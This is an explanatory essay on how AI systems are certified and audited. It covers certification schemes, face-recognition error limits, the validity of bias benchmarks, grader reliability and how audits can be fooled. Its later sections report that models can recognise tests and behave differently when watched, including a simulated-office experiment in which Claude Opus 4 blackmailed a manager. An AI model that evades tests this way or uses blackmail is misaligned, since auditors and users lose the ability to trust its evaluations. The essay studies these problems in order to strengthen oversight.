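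Autischer and colleagues don't explain why they chose 60%. The rebuilt model would have failed a 60% minimum and the improved one passed it, but both would have failed a 70% minimum. An independent assessor might have asked for a reason, or required each age group to reach the minimum. Autischer and colleagues point out that they were assessing their own system and that a third party would have provided additional validation. The exercise did improve the system, and without it nobody would have compared the groups. But the pass means only that the system met targets its assessors had chosen, in two of the six areas.

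It would not satisfy the AI Act either. Emotion recognition falls under the biometrics section of Annex III, so as things stand, a commercial provider would need assessment by a notified body once the rules apply. The Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Who tests and who sets the pass mark

Other schemes specify the tests in more detail. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe one that the Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed with CertX, a Swiss certifier. They identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI models and selected 50 for trials, considering relevance, running time and computing costs. Their software can rerun the tests automatically whenever a developer changes the code or data. This partly answers the objection that a test certificate covers only one version,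 because a vendor could repeat the same tests for each monthly update.

In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They worked out how much electronic noise and variation in brightness a skin camera was likely to produce, then simulated these disturbances 1,000 times for each test image. Average accuracy was 71.3% with moderate noise, and 67.5% with strong noise combined with a large change in brightness. Expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.21, so the model's confidence became less trustworthy as the images got worse.

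The example sets no target for accuracy, so these results are neither a pass nor a fail. The table of results also omits accuracy on undisturbed images, which a reader would need to work out how much the disturbances reduced accuracy. The reported 95% interval for the last accuracy figure is 67.5% plus or minus 35 points, which extends past 100%, so it can't be an ordinary margin of error for average accuracy.

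Denzel and colleagues criticise the Fraunhofer, LNE and IEEE schemes as vague about how to test a system. Their own scheme is more specific about methods, but the applicant still defines the expected performance and chooses and justifies the metrics. The scheme didn't yet cover fairness when Forster and colleagues wrote their paper. They planned to add it, but noted that the field had no universally accepted metrics.

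TÜV AUSTRIA's TRUSTED AI certificate uses the statistical testing that Nessler and colleagues proposed. The developer sets the minimum requirements. After checking its catalogue of requirements, TÜV AUSTRIA reviews documents, interviews staff, and inspects the model and its protection against manipulation. The audit also covers unjustified discrimination. TÜV AUSTRIA started with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, because such models have clearly defined tasks. It quotes three to four months for the whole process.

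A hiring vendor could apply for this certificate now if its tool is a supervised model. The statistics would be sounder than in the emotion-recognition trial because the test would use new random samples from a defined population. But a buyer would still need to know which error rates the vendor had promised. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outlines the catalogue, tells readers to request the requirements by email. Autischer and colleagues rejected this catalogue for their first attempt because its developers had not published it in full.

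CertifAIEd, a programme from the international engineering association IEEE, covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Trained assessors check evidence about a system against IEEE's criteria, which don't include a general limit on error rates. Singapore's AI Verify is a set of free software and checklists that companies can use to test their own systems for fairness, robustness and explainability. It produces a report, not a certificate, and its developers let users decide what results are acceptable.

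India has a standard specifically for fairness, TEC 57050:2023. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) presents it as a framework for assessing and rating AI systems that also covers certification. Agarwal works for the government department whose engineering centre wrote the standard. The assessment includes a step for setting thresholds, which makes it more explicit about them than most schemes, but the thresholds still depend on the system and its risks.

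| Scheme | What it examines | Who tests | Who sets the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One application, in up to six areas | Developer or outside assessor | Developer, with reasons |
| Swiss scheme | Mainly reliability, transparency, human oversight and security | Developer and certifier | Applicant |
| TRUSTED AI | Performance on random samples, plus security, ethics and data protection | TÜV AUSTRIA | Developer, according to risk |
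| IEEE CertifAIEd | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Trained assessor | IEEE sets criteria, but no general error limit |
| AI Verify | Fairness, robustness and explainability, plus process checks | Usually the company itself | No pass mark |
| TEC 57050 | Fairness | Developer or independent auditor | Set during each assessment |

An outside tester can prevent a vendor from hiding bad results but can't tighten a lenient target. The certifier also has a commercial interest in keeping its clients. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, warns that industry can capture certification bodies. It recommends disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent decisions. Such checks would be hard to run on the schemes in the table, because two certifiers could follow the rules and still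 apply different targets to the same tool.

The people who sell certificates may also help write the standards. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release issued through the news service APA-OTS, TÜV AUSTRIA's joint venture TRUSTIFAI advertises that experts from its circle sit on the committees drafting standards for the AI Act. These experts probably know more than most people about what a laboratory can measure, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that companies would pay TRUSTIFAI to help them meet.

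### Face recognition

Face verification software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can make a false match, accepting two different people as one, or a false non-match, rejecting two photographs of the same person. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for many years. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on images that the developers can't see. Its 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Differences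 in false non-matches were generally much smaller.

Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that the training data may have caused much of the problem, although NIST did not investigate the cause. A buyer could use the results to choose a fairer product, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* calls for assurance schemes that make such choices possible. NIST measures the algorithms but does not certify them or set a pass mark.

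A limit on the overall error rate would not be enough. Suppose the limit is 1 false match per 10,000 comparisons, and 90% of the comparisons in a test involve a group with a rate of 0.5 per 10,000, while 10% involve a group with a rate of 5 per 10,000. The software would pass with an overall rate of 0.95 per 10,000, even though the second group's rate is five times the limit.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, standardises how testers measure and report differences between demographic groups in biometric systems. It leaves users of the results to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Even when everyone agrees on the error rates, the verdict can depend on how the tester summarises them. If four groups have 1, 2, 4 and 8 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the highest rate is eight times the lowest. If a new sample puts the lowest rate at 0.5, that ratio doubles to 16, although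 the highest rate is unchanged.

NIST has suggested dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean instead. For four groups, this mean is the fourth root of the product of their rates. The ratio is 2.8 with the first set of figures and 3.4 with the second, so it depends less on the best group. With a limit of five, the software would pass on this measure but fail on the other. Neither measure works if one group has no false matches.

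The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, sets limits on error rates. When it began certifying biometric components in 2018, it allowed at most one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts by impostors. An accredited laboratory runs the tests, and the upper end of a confidence interval must be within the limit, which is harder to achieve with a small sample. FIDO has since added a programme for software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. This programme also examines how performance varies with skin tone, age and sex. FIDO's members include technology companies, so the industry still influences the limits, but an individual vendor can't choose an easier limit for its own product.

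Several features of the task make such limits practical. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas "qualified" in the hiring example was a panel's opinion. The same two error rates apply to every product. If a laboratory keeps its images secret, developers can't train on them, and the test is equally difficult for every product.

Face comparison also produces many test cases from few volunteers. A laboratory can form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs from 245 people, whereas 245 applicants in a hiring test provide only 245 cases. If the software makes no false matches among these pairs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the false match rate. The true bound is somewhat weaker because the pairs share people and so are not fully independent.

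This advantage largely disappears for small groups. If 12 of the volunteers belong to one ethnic group, they form only 66 pairs with each other. Even if none of those pairs produces a false match, the upper bound on the group's false match rate is about 4.5%, hundreds of times the limit. To show that the group's rate is below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 245 volunteers from that group. NIST can make such comparisons more easily because it has millions of photographs.

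Even in face recognition, a limit on false matches suits only some uses. One false match in 10,000 may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, where an impostor gets only a few attempts. But if the police use the same software to compare a photograph with 10,000 people who are not in it, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The police would need a much lower error rate, and probably a different cut-off.

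A comparable scheme for hiring tools would need a secret set of applications for one type of job and an agreed way to decide who was qualified. A regulator could perhaps assemble such a set for nurses, using licensing requirements and several independent panels. One set could not cover every job, and its owner would have to replace applications as the work and the applicants changed.

### The European drafts on bias, accuracy and robustness

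CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the AI Act that deal with the system's behaviour more directly than EN 18286 does. prEN 18283 (the prefix marks a draft European standard) covers managing bias, and the prEN 18229 series covers accuracy and robustness, along with other subjects such as human oversight. The parts of that series received new numbers in 2026, so the title is a more reliable way to find the draft on accuracy and robustness. By October 2026, there was no finished standard for bias or for accuracy and robustness.

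The Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies gives some idea of what providers will have to test. The Commission asked for specifications that would ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and let providers declare their metrics and results. It defined accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task, which is broader than the share of correct answers. For robustness, it asked the standards bodies to consider errors, faults and inconsistencies, and systems that keep learning after sale. For example, a hiring tool that retrains on recruiters' choices could gradually reinforce their preferences.

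The request also included tools and metrics to measure accuracy against defined levels for particular kinds of system, but only "where justified". General standards are unlikely to contain many such levels. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that standards covering all sectors "cannot fix domain thresholds". They can specify families of test methods, documentation and risk management, while standards for individual sectors deal with local conditions. Providers of most hiring tools would probably have to choose and justify the metric and the tolerance themselves.

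The choice would then have more legal weight than it does under a voluntary catalogue. Suppose the finished bias standard let a provider set its own tolerance, and a hiring vendor justified a gap of 15 percentage points in true positive rates. Once the Commission had cited the standard, the vendor would benefit from the legal presumption. A regulator who thought the gap was too large would have to challenge the vendor's reasons, because the standard would set no limit.

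Common test methods would still be useful. If every vendor had to report true positive rates by sex, with sample sizes and confidence intervals, an employer could compare two tools and choose its own limit. At present, one vendor can report overall accuracy and another an impact ratio, so their figures don't show which tool rejects fewer qualified women.

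## Validity and repeatability of the tests

Common reporting rules would help employers compare hiring tools only if the tests behind the figures were sound. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to, and it is repeatable if running it again gives much the same result. A ruler missing its first centimetre gives the same wrong height every time, so its measurements are repeatable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models, links validity with systematic errors like the ruler's, and reliability with random ones.

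### Constructs and their measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the term "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, people choose something observable and assume a relationship between the two. Even height requires an assumption:

measured height = true height + error

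If measurement errors average out to zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to the truth. On dating websites, however, men exaggerate their height more than women do. Collecting more profiles would not correct this, and the height difference between the sexes would look larger than it is.

Accurate data can also produce a wrong measurement. Britain's Universal Credit system treated the wages paid within a one-month window as a person's monthly income. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could treat them as earning £2,000 a month and reduce their benefits.

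In the hiring test, the construct is being qualified and the measurement is the panel's verdict. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a paper on search engines, summarises. Applied to the panel, they lead to these questions:

- Face validity: does a panel's verdict look like a plausible measure of who is qualified?
- Content validity: do the recruiters consider everything that matters for the job?
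- Convergent validity: do their verdicts agree with other measures, such as a skills test?
- Discriminant validity: are they partly judging something else, such as how well people write CVs?
- Predictive validity: do the people they approve do well once hired?
- Hypothesis validity: do the verdicts fit what researchers already know about the work?
- Consequential validity: what happens once vendors start designing tools to match the panel?

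Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness itself as a contested construct. They argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values, and that presenting them as mathematics excludes the people the systems affect.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators justify their benchmarks. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and used a language model to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

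| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Most of the papers compared models without checking whether chance could explain the differences. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore rough. It is easier to establish whether a paper reports a statistical test.

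Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who create benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep other skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Report the limits of any reused data.
5. Guard against models having seen the questions in training.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Explain why the benchmark is valid.

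The second recommendation matters because about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model can give the right answer and still fail because of its formatting. The third applies to benchmarks that reuse school exams. An exam taken without a calculator contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

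### Whether bias tests agree

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls many bias benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived questions to provoke a biased answer. One such test gives the model a sentence about a physician who hired a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks whom "he" refers to. It then replaces "he" with "she" and compares the answers.

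They compared three such tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. Each story, profile or exercise was about someone in a given occupation. If m and f are the shares of men and women that a model produces for an occupation, two of their measures are:

neutrality = average of |m − f| over all occupations

skew = average of (m − f) over all occupations

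If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, its skew across those two jobs is 0 because the opposite biases cancel out, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. A third measure is how closely the results match stereotypes.

When Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one scored as the least biased on every trick test. It was the least biased in only two of the nine realistic comparisons (three tasks with three measures each), whereas a random choice would be right in three on average. But results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a tester can't simply replace the trick tests with one realistic task, such as writing bedtime stories. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and one type of bias. Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in newer models, where most of the bias in their hiring experiments appeared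 only with realistic prompts.

Different methods can also rank the same models differently. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) tested five models for bias about nationality. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, second when another model graded its replies, and third when a program compared the sentiment of its replies about different nationalities. It lost marks on BBQ partly by being cautious. For example, it declined to say who "is a rude guest" in a question that described a British guest being rude at a party. The model that graded the replies was Llama 3.1 70B, also one of the five models tested, so that ranking may favour the Llama models.

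Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Rankings on different bias benchmarks often correlated weakly or negatively. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. One BBQ item reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

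How a benchmark is built also affected the rankings. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark were more alike than gender scores from two different benchmarks. In a statistical model that included both scoring format and subject, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a particular benchmark is invalid, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models countered stereotypes when a question raised them openly but reproduced them in tasks that tested associations indirectly. The researchers, who work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety testing, found that stereotype scores for the same model and groups differed by up to 0.43 between types of task. Even if each test is valid, a buyer can't assume that a model that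 does well on one bias test will do well on another. Yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

Combining several tests requires deciding how much each one counts. *HALF* (2025) weights results by 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm bias could cause in each use, which ranks models substantially differently than a plain average does.

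### Repeated runs and changed prompts

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests language models that assess call-centre staff. It first repeats identical requests, as Keita and colleagues did in their salary study, to separate bias from random variation in the models' answers.

Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's layout. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from two fairness benchmarks, using 22 layouts that differed in how they presented the answer choices and whether the model had to answer before or after giving its reasons. Five runs of each layout produced 110 scores for every model and category. Layout accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in these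 scores in a typical case, depending on the measure. If layout had no effect, the figure would be about 19% by chance.

These percentages don't show how large the effect is, because layout can account for most of the variation even when the scores vary little. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the bias score for physical appearance ranged from −0.002 to 0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1. The 57-fold difference and change of direction that Tang and colleagues report reflect a ratio that is so large only because one score is almost zero. It matters more that one tester could report no bias where another, using a different layout, would report some.

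Tang and colleagues propose testing a model by watching how it behaves in conversation. Two copies of the model discuss a question, and the tester counts how often one adopts the other's answer after they disagree. The tester also checks whether the rate changes when one copy has a stated race, sex or age. The study covered 8 million conversations and found patterns for each model that held across benchmarks. That is good evidence that the test is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the patterns predict how a hiring tool would treat applicants.

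Image generators are also sensitive to wording. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt alters the demographic mix of the people pictured. Testers therefore need to publish their prompts and settings.

A company can replace the model behind an online service without changing the service's name, so a tester who repeats the same prompts may be testing a different model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Some companies let customers request a dated version, but outsiders can no longer repeat a test on that version once the company withdraws it.

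### Joint tests and automated graders

National AI institutes have tested models together to develop common methods. According to NIST, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in late 2024, using three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to learn how to work together. Two larger exercises followed, led mostly by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of whether two models refused harmful requests in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payments.

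Both exercises compared automated graders' judgments with those of people. In the language tests, the grader disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the agent tests, one grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%.

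A grader that works better in some languages than in others can show differences in a model's behavior that don't exist. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20% of requests in both English and Telugu. If the grader catches 90% of them in English but only 60% in Telugu, the reported rates are 18% and 12%, and the model looks safer in Telugu. The same would happen if a grader missed more errors about one ethnic group than another.

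Human annotators are also an imperfect standard. In the agent tests, they disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some questions were also valid only in certain countries. One tested whether models would help users infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the question did not test lawbreaking for the Canadian annotators.

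The exercises provide less evidence on whether independent laboratories get the same results. Singapore ran the main tests in the language exercise, and the other institutes mostly translated prompts and annotated replies. Vij and colleagues judged three English runs and two Japanese runs sufficiently consistent, and Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language. The main agent results for fraud and data leaks come from a single run of 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

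Desai and colleagues made a more direct comparison by checking their rankings against HELM, an established collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required an exact written answer, probably because HELM's prompts include worked examples. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these averages are rough.

### What an accredited laboratory would have to show

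Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent and impartial, that its methods suit their purpose and that it has evaluated the uncertainty of its results. Where possible, it must also compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers specified tests, so a laboratory accredited to test face-matching systems would need a separate assessment to be accredited to test hiring tools.

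Measurement specialists distinguish between variation within one laboratory and variation between laboratories. If the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the total for results from different laboratories is:

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose laboratories measure the gap in true positive rates between men and women, with a standard deviation of 1 point within a laboratory (s₁) and 3 points between laboratories (s₂). The combined standard deviation is about 3.2 points. Two results from the same laboratory will usually be within 2.8 points of each other (1.96 × √2 × 1), but results from two laboratories may differ by up to 8.8 points. With a five-point limit, one laboratory could easily pass a tool that another fails. No published study appears to report s₁ and s₂ for a fairness test of a hiring tool.

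The laboratory would also have to defend the test's validity. For example, if it used BBQ accuracy to measure bias, it would need to explain how it separated bias from poor reasoning.

### Showing the auditor a different model

A vendor can pass even a valid and repeatable test by submitting a system that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking of chatbots. That version came second, but the downloadable version ranked far lower when the organisers added it. Meta had disclosed that its entry was experimental, though many readers missed this.

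A hiring vendor could close the gap in true positive rates by selecting 20 more of the 100 qualified women in the laboratory's test, which would change only 2% of the 1,000 decisions. It might come close to this by lowering the cut-off for women whenever a request came from the laboratory's account.

The laboratory could check whether it was given the same version as customers by sending the same applications through an ordinary customer's account. If the two versions disagree on 5% of applications, 59 randomly chosen applications give a 95% chance of finding at least one difference, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Random variation in a language model's answers would make the comparison harder. If the vendor sells only to employers it knows, the laboratory would need a customer's help.

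Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods, publish their findings, run and repeat tests, and continue this work over time. Auditors often have little power to insist on these conditions. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and the institutes' joint exercises. In these cases, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it depended on never had more than partial independence. A company that can withdraw access can also discourage an auditor from publishing bad results.

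### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test even if the vendor didn't intend it to. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In the 2026 hiring study by Vohra and Ravikiran, models usually identified a request as a bias test when asked about its purpose. Seah and colleagues saw agents recognise a test less often, in at least two of the 156 English tasks for one agent and at least five for the other. The true counts may be higher, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

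Recognising a test may change what a model does, though not necessarily. The clearest evidence for this is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail a manager in a simulated office. The model blackmailed the manager in more than half of the runs where its reasoning treated the situation as real, but in fewer than a tenth of those where its reasoning treated it as a test. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so recognising the test may not explain the whole gap.

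The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. One agent that Seah and colleagues tested created a false identity for an application while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had believed the request was real.

### Making a false pass harder

An auditor with the model's weights and logs of its past decisions can rerun real applications and check that the results match. The auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations, which an ordinary account doesn't allow. But the vendor has to trust auditors with trade secrets and applicants' personal data, and running a large model requires expensive computers. If the hiring tool relies on another company's model, the vendor may have no weights to hand over, and a dishonest vendor could alter the logs.

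Auditors who get this access need the skills to use it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assessors were a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap lists shortages of skilled people and limited access to information about AI systems among the obstacles these assessors face.

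A secret test set keeps developers from training on the questions. But if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives every question during the first test and could save them for the next one. The auditor therefore has to run the model elsewhere or keep writing new questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, like the one about *The Waste Land*. And even if the questions stay secret, a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

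Tests on live traffic are harder for a system to recognise than laboratory tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring cars on the road. An auditor of a hiring tool could examine a sample of real decisions or mix invented applications with genuine ones. But real records often lack group labels, and the tool has already rejected people by the time an auditor finds a fault. Invented applications can waste recruiters' time. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a compromise, a joint exercise with Korea that used more realistic tasks and tools in a simulated setting.

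The commitments and zero-knowledge proofs used in *FairProof* can also prove which model produced a decision. The vendor commits to the model's weights when the auditor tests it, and each later decision comes with a proof that the same weights produced it. Generating these proofs takes computing time. In 2024, a method called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof covers the cut-off score and the instructions to the model only if the commitment includes them, and it can't prevent a model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

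Poretschkin calls for continuous testing methods in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* because systems change after a test. A full laboratory test of every update would be too expensive, but an employer could run the same few hundred applications through the tool each week and order a full test when the decisions change noticeably. This could reveal an unannounced update, but the employer would first have to measure how many decisions change between two runs of the same version.
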